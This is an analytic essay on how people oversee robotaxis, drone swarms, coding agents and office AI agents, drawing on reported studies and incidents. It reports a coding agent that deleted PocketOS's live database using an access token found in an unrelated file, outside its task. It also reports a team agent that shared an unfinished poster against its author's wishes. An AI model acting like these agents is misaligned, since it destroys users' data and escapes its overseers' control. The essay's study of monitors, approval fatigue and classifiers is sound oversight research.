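Waymo's remote assistants work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only a team in the United States that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car. Waymo told Congress that staff had never done this on American roads, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla's assistants, by contrast, can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which is based on letters from seven companies.

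Advice can still determine what a car does. The Markey report describes a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after an assistant gave the car incorrect information. The software could in principle have rejected the advice, but didn't. So an assistant who cannot steer the car or force it to do anything may still remove the last obstacle to a mistake.

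All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their assistants intervene. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, replied only that the frequency varies. May Mobility, a shuttle company, argued that the figures change quickly and that comparisons between companies could mislead. This objection has some merit, since one company's cars may request confirmation in situations where another's stop. But without the number and length of requests, nobody outside a company can calculate NT or IT, or judge whether one assistant for every 43 cars is safe.

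### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco shut off traffic lights at major junctions. It affected up to 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights on.

The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The power cut caused a spike in requests, which created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

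An assistant who reached a waiting car could help it, but no assistant could clear the queue or change the rule that kept adding to it. The company could do both, though more slowly. It told the fleet to pull over, brought the cars back to their depots in waves and prepared an update so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively", as Smart Cities Dive (2025) reported. Several groups of staff thus shared control of the fleet, and the assistants had very little of it.

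According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. If a system treats every request as a separate problem, an assistant can't see that order and may give a good answer to a car that still can't move because another Waymo is in front of it.

### A queue with round numbers

The real rates are secret, so suppose that each of the 3,000 cars sends one request an hour and that each request takes an assistant one minute. That makes 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours, of work every hour. The 70 assistants can do 70 hours of work in that time, so they are busy 71 per cent of the time. Now suppose a power cut triples the requests.

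| | Normal hour | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per car per hour | 1 | 3 |
| New work per hour | 50 hours | 150 hours |
| Work that 70 assistants can do | 70 hours | 70 hours |
| Change in the backlog | none | +80 hours |
| Fan-out per assistant | 60 cars | 20 cars |
| Cars that 70 assistants can support | 4,200 | 1,400 |

In the normal hour, each car runs for 59 minutes and needs help for one, so the basic formula gives a fan-out of 59/1 + 1 = 60 cars per assistant, more than the actual 43. During the power cut, a car runs for only 19 minutes between requests, and fan-out drops to 20. The assistants are as good as before, but they can now cover fewer than half the cars.

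The backlog at first grows by 80 requests a minute, or 80 hours of work per hour. Growth slows as more cars stop, because a car waiting for an answer doesn't send another request. The queue levels off when about 1,600 of the 3,000 cars are waiting, since the rest send only the 70 requests a minute that the assistants can answer. Each waiting car then waits about 23 minutes. If the lights came back on at that moment and requests returned to normal, the assistants would still need about 50 minutes to clear the queue.

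A manager who looked only at averages would see little of this. Over a day with one such hour and 23 normal ones, an average of 54 hours of new work arrives each hour, or 77 per cent of what the staff can do. The average is a poor guide because the cars do not always need help independently of each other. A power cut affects thousands of them at once, and they all respond in the same way because they run the same software. Adding more cars then raises the peak without smoothing the load. If the requests were independent, random variation would typically add or remove about 7 from the 50 that arrive in a normal minute. More than 70 would arrive in only a few minutes out of every thousand, and staff would clear the excess within the next few minutes. With a larger fleet, the variation would be even smaller relative to the load.

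The Markey report discusses latency at length. This is the time a signal takes to travel between car and assistant, which Waymo gives as about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A fraction of a second could matter if an assistant is looking at an outdated picture of a moving scene. In the invented power cut, however, the wait for a free assistant is more than 5,000 times as long as the longer of these delays. A regulator who wants to know whether remote help arrives in time should ask for the longest waits on the worst days as well as the latency.

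### Fewer requests for the person

Companies can hire more assistants, but in the example they would need 150 of them to keep up with the peak, and in a normal hour two thirds of their time would go unused. They can also try to reduce what reaches each person. The theoretical basis for this is the law of requisite variety, which the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. It holds that a controller can keep a system within bounds only if the controller's range of responses matches the range of disturbances. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, apply the law to companies with many AI agents and propose the condition

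*V*(human) × *G* ≥ *V*(agents).

Here *V*(agents) is the variety of behaviour that people have to deal with, *V*(human) is the variety they can handle unaided, and *G* is the gain from tools that sort, summarise or filter. The condition has to hold at the peak, not just on average, and Telukunta and colleagues would block deployment of any system that fails it.

The condition should hold at the peak, but it is less clear what to count. If each request in the example counts as one unit, people can handle 4,200 an hour and the power cut produces 9,000, so *G* must be at least 2.14. But that measures the volume of requests rather than their variety. A thousand cars at traffic lights that have lost power may all have the same problem, and one correct instruction to the whole fleet could solve it. Fifty cars with unrelated problems could require more variety from the staff while producing much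 less work. The paper's more formal version, stated in terms of entropy, doesn't settle what to count. It requires the variety of the oversight to be at least as large as the information that the oversight and the agents' behaviour share, which is true of any two variables and so can't rule anything out.

A common way to raise *G* is to send people only the exceptions. Waymo's assistants, for example, see a car only when it sends a request, so they never see one whose software is confidently wrong. In the most automated version of Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, operators similarly lost track of drones even though the computer did most of the work. Telukunta and colleagues suggest sending the most severe alerts straight to a senior manager. This keeps them from getting stuck in a review queue, but only if the software classifies them as severe. They also describe a hypothetical case in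 which one agent mistakes a harmless login problem for a break-in and records this in a shared memory. Other agents then lock accounts, and staff receive thousands of plausible tickets with no sign that they all stem from one error. Filtering the tickets one at a time would not help, because staff need to see what the tickets have in common.

Waymo's update to make the cars more decisive reduces the number of requests they send. In the queue example, the load would return to normal if the cars resolved two of every three power-cut requests themselves. But assistants no longer see the crossings that the cars handle themselves, so any mistake in the new rule will repeat across the fleet without a person there to catch the first case. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often assistants used to correct the cars when asked for confirmation, which the companies have not published either.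 If assistants almost never corrected them, the confirmations mainly caused delay.

A vehicle can also have a safe fallback when nobody answers. Aurora told Senator Markey that its truck would then carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This protects a single truck well but is less reassuring for a large fleet in a city, where many vehicles may need to pull over at once and there may be nowhere to do so.

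### Putting an orchestrator in between

A more ambitious remedy is an orchestrator, an AI agent that directs the other agents and reports to the person. Zhou (2025), in *OrchVis*, argues for an orchestrator because the effort a person needs to directly coordinate groups of agents grows at least in proportion to the number of groups. In the paper's example, a user wants to plan a trip to San Francisco. The orchestrator divides the request into goals such as a flight, a hotel and an itinerary, and assigns each to a specialised agent. The user checks the goals before the work begins and then sees progress on each. If the flight would arrive too late for an evening show, the system marks the conflict and suggests repairs. By default it hides the smaller goals and which agent does what, and it leaves out the steps that led to a completed goal, though the user can open the plan to inspect it.

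This is a sensible choice for a holiday, where the user mostly cares about the result. It works less well when a goal can be met in an unacceptable way. A user who sees that the hotel is booked has little reason to check which personal data an agent sent to book it. The OFFSET dispatcher is an early example of the same arrangement, and its commander had to check its decisions when an assignment that followed its rules could have put people in danger.

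Summaries can also mislead when they combine different things in one score. Zhou's system scores each goal by adding the share of essential conditions it meets to a weighted share of the optional ones. If the weight is 0.5, a plan that meets four of five essential conditions and every optional one scores 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. A plan that meets all five essential conditions and two of five optional ones scores 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, so the plan that misses an essential condition scores higher. The system guards against this with a separate yes-or-no mark for whether the goal has been achieved, which the person would need to look at first. Zhou has not yet tested with users whether the display helps them oversee the agents.

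Each additional level can introduce its own errors. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn that in a long chain of delegation, each agent may pass on an instruction that breaks no rule without questioning whether it still fits the original purpose. They want agents to stop and ask a person when a request is permissible but ambiguous. This would restore some control but also send requests back to the queue that the orchestrator was supposed to shorten. They compare the problem to the span of control in human organisations, the number of workers one manager can manage, which varies with the task and with how serious mistakes would be. They argue for establishing how many AI agents a person can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. That is a better definition of capacity than the number of vehicles deployed, and it would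 apply equally to the software agents that now work in large numbers for single developers.

Another way to divide authority is to arrange the system so that neither the person nor the orchestrator has to judge every action. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a hierarchy of agents that has coordinated simulated teams of 200 aircraft. Learned models propose actions, and a separate rules engine checks each consequential one against fixed physical limits before it is carried out. The person sets the aims and constraints, approves consequential actions and can override the system. The rules engine does not get tired and can check 200 aircraft as carefully as one, but it catches only violations of limits that somebody has written down. The person has to catch any other problems when approving actions, so their time still limits fan-out. If each of the 200 aircraft needed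 one approval every 20 minutes, the person would receive ten requests a minute and have six seconds for each. Someone who needs a full minute to judge a proposal could properly examine only one in ten.

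## Developers supervising coding agents

Software developers now face much the same problem as the drone swarm's commander, and they also have to judge the finished work. A developer gives a coding agent a goal, such as adding refunds to a billing program. The agent reads the existing code, writes new code, runs commands on the developer's computer and tests the result. It may ask for permission to run a command or change a file. It then submits a pull request, a proposed change that somebody reviews before it becomes part of the product. The developer can have other agents working at the same time.

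Companies increasingly design their tools for developers who supervise several agents at once. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, reports that Anthropic redesigned the desktop version of its coding agent, Claude Code, so that users can manage several sessions side by side. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes a further step, an orchestrator that keeps checking the other agents' output and brings the person only the decisions a human must make. Osmani thinks some people who work this way may already be running hundreds or thousands of agents.

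Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about keeping track of their agents. They found four kinds of work: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the task with it, watching it as it runs, and reviewing the result. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and one of their shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, so other workplaces may differ.

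Anyone assigned to approve actions or review code provides nominal oversight, even if the review can't catch errors. Oversight is effective only if the person detects the errors that matter and can act on them in time. Researchers have begun to measure the gap between nominal and effective oversight of coding agents.

### How often users approve and interrupt

In February 2026 Anthropic published data on how people use Claude Code. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in showing that people can safely give the agent more freedom. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of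 work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, which is plausible because someone who approves every action has little reason to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when something looks wrong. But at the time, Claude Code required manual approval of each action by default, and *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026), a reprint of Anthropic's text, acknowledges that some users may have been configuring the product to match a preference they already had. Another possible explanation is that people who find an agent unreliable give up long before their 750th session.

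The interruption rate does not show whether people interrupt at the right moments. Suppose an agent gets 8 of 100 steps wrong. One developer interrupts five times, each time at a faulty step. Another interrupts nine times, but only three of those steps are faulty. The second developer interrupts more often but catches fewer mistakes.

Approval rates are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts, and warned of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention. By August the figure was 97 per cent. A high rate doesn't necessarily mean that people are inattentive, because most commands are harmless. If 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect supervisor approves 99 per cent. A supervisor who refuses 30 requests at random approves 97 per cent and will usually stop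 none of the dangerous ones. To tell the two apart, someone has to plant a dangerous request and see which supervisor refuses it.

### A dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers recruited through a research company. ITmedia's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由* describes the test. The testers did coding tasks without knowing what the experiment measured. At some point the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

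The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. They caught about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. Anthropic tested the same commands with "auto mode", which replaces the person with a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and unsafe. The classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on.

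The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the classifier let through. Both therefore blocked the same 137, and neither blocked the remaining 110.

| | Commands stopped | Share of 1,053 |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 143 | 13.6% |
| Classifier alone | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either one | 943 | 89.6% |
| Neither | 110 | 10.4% |

If a person had also checked every command, the person and the classifier together would have stopped six more commands than the classifier alone. By the chess measure, that is a synergy of 0.6 percentage points. The person would have had to make a decision at every prompt.

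The paid testers worked in a special environment and had less to lose than developers working on their own company's systems, so they might have read the prompts more carefully with real data at stake. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an opinion piece by a software vendor, treats the figures as more credible because Anthropic had the least commercial reason to publish a bad one. But Anthropic published them in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* to explain that product decision, and a poor human score supported it. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged in May and June. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the experiment, though users chose their own mode, perhaps to suit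 the task.

ITmedia also reports that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of single permission requests, which suggests that people are not always careless. A plan shows what the agent is trying to do, and there is only one to read, whereas a single command can be hard to judge without that context and is usually followed by another within minutes. Users may reject plans for reasons of taste, so the 39 per cent is not a detection rate. But it is consistent with the interviews, in which developers described planning with the agent as part of their oversight.

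### More output than anyone can read

In October 2026 Anthropic published *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of its own workforce. Two of its four authors are economists at the company and two work elsewhere, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. In March 2026 the company's agents worked more hours in total than its staff for the first time, Business Today reported. By August interactive agents alone, which employees direct themselves, worked six hours for every human hour. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express.

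The coding agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) instead describes this figure as the share of delays that came from waiting for people, which would be compatible with much less waiting overall. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein's reading agrees with the first version. His *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) says the agents spend more time waiting for people than working.

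The six-to-one ratio may or may not include that waiting. If it does, the average employee has about six sessions open during working hours, but only 1.2 of them are active. If the ratio counts only active work, about 30 sessions are open and six are active. Some sessions also run at night, which would lower these numbers. The ratio measures how many agents people start and is weak evidence of how many they can follow.

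Hochstein points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. For control, waiting can even be a good sign. A coding agent that waits for a developer usually does no harm, unlike a driverless car, which may block a street while it waits for advice. The danger is that people under pressure to reduce the waiting will approve things faster.

The study also used the amount of text per session to estimate how long employees would need to read everything their interactive agents write. For engineering and research, the estimate was 424 hours a week. Someone who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through less than a tenth of that. Financial Express reported estimates of 43 hours for finance and 35 for sales, though the study's own summary gives half a working week for non-technical staff. Nobody needs to read all of this output, since much of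 it consists of intermediate steps, but employees need some way to find the parts that matter.

Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as monitoring groups of agents and building tools that show what the agents are doing. It rose from 10 per cent of employees' interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. These are shares of sessions, so they don't measure how much of the working day people spend managing agents. Employees also use agents for some of this management, which adds another layer that somebody has to check. Hochstein relates such changes to a central idea in automation research since the 1980s, that new automation gives people different work, some of it entirely new, rather than simply less of it.

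### Code that looked fine

Permission prompts are about what an agent does while it works. A developer also has to notice when the finished code is wrong, which is often harder because nothing about it looks dangerous. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people notice such errors.

Thirty-six people who could program in Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with an obvious defect and one with a silent defect. Participants had to run a set of automatic checks before handing in each solution, and only the obvious defects made the checks fail. The researchers had told everyone at the start that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

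In one task, the agent wrote a function that calculated what each club member owed. The instructions required it to subtract refunds, but it did not. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this error. A participant could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the balance was not zero. In another task, the code merged overlapping classes in the same room, but it also merged two classes when one started just as the other ended.

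Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully participants think they checked and how confident they are in the solution. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as reading the code, running it or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect. Of 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, participants fixed 28, or 39 per cent. The researchers traced where oversight failed for the other 43.

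| What the participant did | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from it | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, bringing the total to 28. A manager who measured activity would conclude that people had overseen 92 per cent of the tasks. Most of the misses came from checks that could not have revealed the error, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five cases people had the evidence on the screen and did not see what it meant.

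Participants' confidence did not help distinguish good solutions from bad ones. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect remained. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful, but only relative to the same person's other ratings. People who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, versus 5.8 minutes for those who missed it, and they spent more of that time without typing, so careful reading may look like inactivity in a log. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish the two groups.

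Nine of 12 participants found the refund error, but only one found the error with adjoining classes, so the overall detection rate of 39 per cent depends on which errors the researchers planted. The rate rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after the participants had seen how their first three solutions had fared. Their checks were better targeted in the second round, though no more frequent.

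An obvious failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the result is only suggestive and worth testing in a larger experiment.

Developers could be better or worse at catching faults in real work than in the experiment. Several participants said they would check more if the stakes were higher. But two thirds of the agent's first solutions were faulty, whereas a developer using a good agent may see dozens of correct solutions before a bad one. If a single success is enough to make people less careful, developers could be more likely to miss that bad solution. The tasks were also single functions, much smaller than the changes agents now make.

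### Whether a better display helps

One possible response is to give people a better record of what the agent did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried this with a web-browsing agent. Throughout, users could view the agent's execution trace, a step-by-step record of its reasoning and actions with screenshots.

In the first of three small studies, 12 employees of a technology company gave the agent several jobs. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and some had doubts about what the agent was doing but decided not to look into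 them.

The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so the gap is only suggestive. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable, which makes the gap easier to understand, because an agent can follow a reasonable process and still make a mistake, such as copying the wrong price from the right page.

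A third study tested a new display built around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident than with the old display. This is a concern for orchestrators that summarise other agents' work. A company that measured only speed would count the display as a success, but if people use the time saved to review more cases at the same accuracy, they will let through more errors per hour, and with more confidence.

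### The claim of ten agents

Davenport has suggested that people can follow perhaps ten agents, but none of the studies here tests that figure directly. By the basic fan-out formula, one person can keep up with ten agents only if each runs on its own for at least nine times as long as the person takes to deal with it.

In Anthropic's February data, the median work step in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. With ten such agents, the developer would have five seconds for each step. The longest steps, about one in a thousand, lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026. With ten agents running that long, the developer would have five minutes for each. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who fixed a silent defect in one short function took nearly 11 minutes for the whole task. For the developer to give ten agents that much attention, each would have to run for over an hour and a half.

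Davenport's estimate of ten agents per developer is plausible but not established. A developer may easily follow ten agents that reformat documents but struggle with two that change a payment system. The estimate also leaves out the time needed to recall what each agent was doing. An engineer at Anthropic described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Researchers could test the estimate by planting the same defects in the work of two, five, ten and twenty agents and counting how many the developer finds each time.

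### Losing the skill to supervise

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). When a machine takes over routine work, the person remains responsible for the cases it can't handle but no longer gets the practice needed to handle them. One participant in the interviews that preceded *Looks Fine to Me* said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI generated everything.

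The experiment offers some evidence that those skills matter. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. The exact figures are uncertain because the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. It also didn't follow anyone over time, so it can't show whether using agents makes people worse programmers. But it does suggest that people learn to catch an agent's mistakes by learning to program, and that long practice in delegating is not a substitute.

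If that is right, companies may save money now but lose skills they will need later. Financial Express reported that the share of junior staff among Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27 to 9 per cent. Juniors traditionally learned by writing the simple code that agents now write, and some of them became the senior engineers who review it. Companies could train people deliberately, for example by having them do some tasks without agents. If agents improve fast enough, the lost skill may also matter less, just as few correspondence chess players today need to calculate better than an engine. But a company that relies on this risks having reviewers who can no longer find subtle mistakes while its agents still make them.

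### Twice the output, no more reversals

Some evidence from real workplaces is more encouraging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reverted, or undid, did not rise. According to Financial Express, Wilmers and colleagues found no significant difference between AI-written and human-written code at Anthropic in how often people later deleted it, removed it because of a bug or reverted it.

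Two separate measurements found no increase in reversals, which is a serious objection to any claim that review has collapsed. If developers were approving large amounts of broken code, many of the failures would probably show up as reversals. The simplest explanation is that the agents' code was about as good as the developers' own, in which case people could check each change less thoroughly without the product getting worse.

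But somebody has to notice an error before it can be reverted. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month, of which 10 are defective, and it reverts 4 of those and misses 6. The team then doubles its output, leaving less time to review each change. Now 30 of 200 changes are defective, and the team reverts 8 and misses 22. It reverts 4 per cent of all changes in both months, but the number of missed defects nearly quadruples. Nothing suggests that this happened at either company, but a constant reversal rate doesn't rule it out. Experts could settle the matter by examining a random sample of accepted changes from scratch.

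### Degraded overseers or better interruptions

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the design of agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Much of the evidence above supports this. People who are asked for permission dozens of times in a session learn to click "yes". When an agent delivers finished work, the developer has to judge code without having gone through the reasoning behind it, and when it writes faster than anyone can read, people have to rely on summaries and passing tests. On this view, it is unfair to blame an inattentive developer, because the product made attention nearly impossible. It also follows that adding a confirmation step does not add much safety.

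Supporters of auto mode agree with much of this diagnosis but conclude that if people stop reading after 50 prompts, they should get fewer prompts, and only where their judgement is needed. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that its classifier blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews. The tool first sends an explanation back to the agent, which can often find a safer way to proceed without asking the user. Only about 7 per cent of chats in this mode interrupt the user at all. The February data from Claude Code may show experienced users adopting the same approach on their own, with fewer approvals and more interruptions.

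The evidence on dangerous commands favours this second view. In Anthropic's test, the classifier stopped more than six times as many as people did, and adding human review to the classifier stopped almost no more. But the classifier still misses some attacks. ITmedia reported that in a separate trial, with synthetic attacks designed to find its weaknesses, it missed 12 per cent at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic improved it. A developer in auto mode never sees a harmful command that the classifier labels safe, just as Waymo's assistants never see a car that makes a mistake without requesting help.

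The case for targeted interruption is much weaker for errors in the work itself. A program that ignores refunds contains no dangerous command, so a classifier that looks for destructive actions is unlikely to stop it. With fewer permission prompts, developers could spend more time reviewing such code, but they could equally start more agents, as Anthropic's employees seem to have done. An experiment could test whether fewer prompts improve supervision by giving two groups the same agents and the same silent defects, removing routine prompts for one group, and comparing how many defects each finds.

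### The deletion of PocketOS's database

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account of the incident. The company was using Cursor's agent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway hosted its data. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live customer data along with the backups that Railway kept on the same volume.

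| Step | Who could have prevented it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The agent meets a credential problem and decides to delete a volume | Anthropic and Cursor | An agent that stops and asks when a fix goes beyond its task |
| It finds an access token in an unrelated file | PocketOS | Keeping tokens where the agent cannot read them |
| The token, made for managing web domains, also permits deletion | Railway | Tokens that work for one purpose only |
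| The agent sends the command to delete the volume | Cursor and PocketOS | A block on destructive commands, or a person who refuses |
| Railway carries out the command at once | Railway | A waiting period before deletion |
| The backups disappear with the data | Railway and PocketOS | Backups in a separate place |

Nobody at PocketOS had individual control during those nine seconds. Crane could have stopped the agent if he had known what it was about to do, but he couldn't have found out in time. The agent wrongly assumed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment and did not check.

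The safeguards in the table differ in how much they depend on human attention. A permission prompt might have worked if someone had read it carefully, but Anthropic's testers let through about six of every seven clearly dangerous commands, and a deletion that seems to affect only a test copy is less obviously dangerous. A classifier would have been more likely to stop the deletion, though it too might have misidentified the volume as a copy. A token limited to managing domains would have prevented the deletion regardless of what the agent tried to do or who was watching. Separate backups would have limited the loss to data added since the last one, but PocketOS's most recent was three months old.

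A waiting period would have made the most difference to the people involved. Railway already delayed deletions that customers requested through its website, but the agent used an older route without this protection. With a delay of a day or two, Crane would have noticed that the service was down and cancelled the deletion, even if he had never looked at the agent's work. Railway restored the data within days and added the delay to the older route.

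## AI agents as members of office teams

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so by running a command. An agent in an office team often has much less power. It may be unable to approve a budget, give an order or overrule anyone, but it can still change what the team does, because colleagues read its messages, pick up its wording and leave problems for it to handle. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* that such an agent cannot take full responsibility for its actions, which leaves it unclear how the team should divide responsibility.

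### Influence without authority

*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two randomised experiments on whether an AI assistant changes how people talk to each other. In the first, 97 people each used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. A hidden instruction made the chatbot's drafts either warm or formal, so some participants often saw "sorry" and others often saw "regarding". Each participant then talked face to face for about five minutes with an interviewer who did not know which version they had used. The interviewer asked, for example, what approach a customer service team should agree on.

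People repeat words from a task they have just done, so the researchers compared what each participant said with the words from that person's own chatbot and with the words that someone in the other group had seen. The average utterance contained 3.00 words from the participant's own chatbot and 2.79 from the other group's chatbot (p = 0.0185). The difference is only about one word in every five utterances, but it appeared in a conversation with a person, when the chatbot was no longer present.

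In the second experiment, 69 people in 20 teams spent 40 minutes on a video call solving a puzzle about which arrangements of gems put a curse on a treasure chest. An assistant called the Puzzle Master played recorded messages at fixed intervals, in either a human or a robotic voice. It gave useful hints to half the teams and irrelevant or misleading ones to the rest. After each message, the teams talked more about whatever it had mentioned. They also adopted the assistant's terms, most strongly when the voice was human and the hints were useful. In those teams, the share of mentions that used the assistant's term rose by 15 percentage points. Teams with an unhelpful assistant did not adopt its names for the main parts of the puzzle, but they adopted some of its words for minor things. Most teams did not trust the assistant, and 77 per cent of participants did not consider it a member of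 the team.

Cohesion depended on the kind of assistant. Riedl and colleagues measured it by the pronouns people used, such as "we". Teams whose assistant was helpful and had a human voice said "we" more than any other pronoun, while teams whose assistant had a human voice but was unhelpful rarely said it. Cohesion was strongest in teams with an unhelpful assistant that had a robotic voice, perhaps because they united against an outsider. This result is tentative because there were only five teams for each kind of assistant. Every team had an assistant, so the experiment cannot show how adding one affects cohesion.

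The recordings could not respond to anyone, so this may not have been an effect of AI. The researchers accept that a printed instruction sheet would probably influence a team in the same way. But nobody can check every phrase a chatbot will produce in advance, as they could with a sheet.

A right to overrule an AI system gives little protection against its influence on what a team discusses. The Puzzle Master made no decisions that anyone could reject, but it changed which part of the puzzle people discussed. They had the power and the time to talk about something else, but probably did not notice that they had a reason to.

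### An agent in the team chat

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* describes "Team Agent", an AI agent that a large technology company added to the chats, documents and bug trackers of more than 20 teams over five months. The company's researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams in June and July 2026. The agent scheduled meetings, summarised discussions and reported software bugs, often without being asked. It also sent people private messages about their tone.

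Some of its work was valuable. When a technical lead asked it for an interesting design document, it found one that a colleague had posted a month earlier and that had been lost in the chat, and the lead approved it. It also found a bug in a way that one participant thought no human would have tried. But it mistook differences between versions of a document for contradictions, and it left so many comments that several developers spent much of their morning dealing with them. It tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. In another team, it posted a link to an unfinished poster that the poster's author had not wanted anyone to see yet.

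People also began to behave differently towards each other. One participant felt they had to sound positive all the time in case the agent complained. Another suspected their team was using the chat less. Some moved hiring decisions and other sensitive subjects to private channels that the agent could not read. One described a "bystander effect" in which the agent reacted to a request for help, colleagues assumed somebody was dealing with it, and nobody helped.

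The agent needed no authority for any of this. However, the evidence is people's own accounts, and only one person described the bystander effect. The researchers deliberately chose people with both positive and negative views, so the interviews do not show how common each reaction was. Message logs from before and after the agent's arrival would be better evidence.

In principle, the teams could limit the agent or switch it off in several ways. Every member signed a consent form before the agent joined. A team administrator chose which folders and documents it could open, and members could change its access to their own files. The tag #NoAgent stopped it from reading a particular message or document. The team could also remove it from the chat.

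These powers did not always give team members control over the agent. The agent could start private conversations only with people on an approved list, yet one participant could not remember anyone on the team agreeing to this. Another felt that the company had forced the agent on the team. A third told the agent to respond less often, and it agreed, but this participant had no idea where it had stored the instruction and compared it to an intern taking orders from nine people. Removing the agent from the chat removed it for everyone, so a member who disliked it probably had to persuade colleagues who found it useful, or talk somewhere else.

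### Nine agents and a sepsis program

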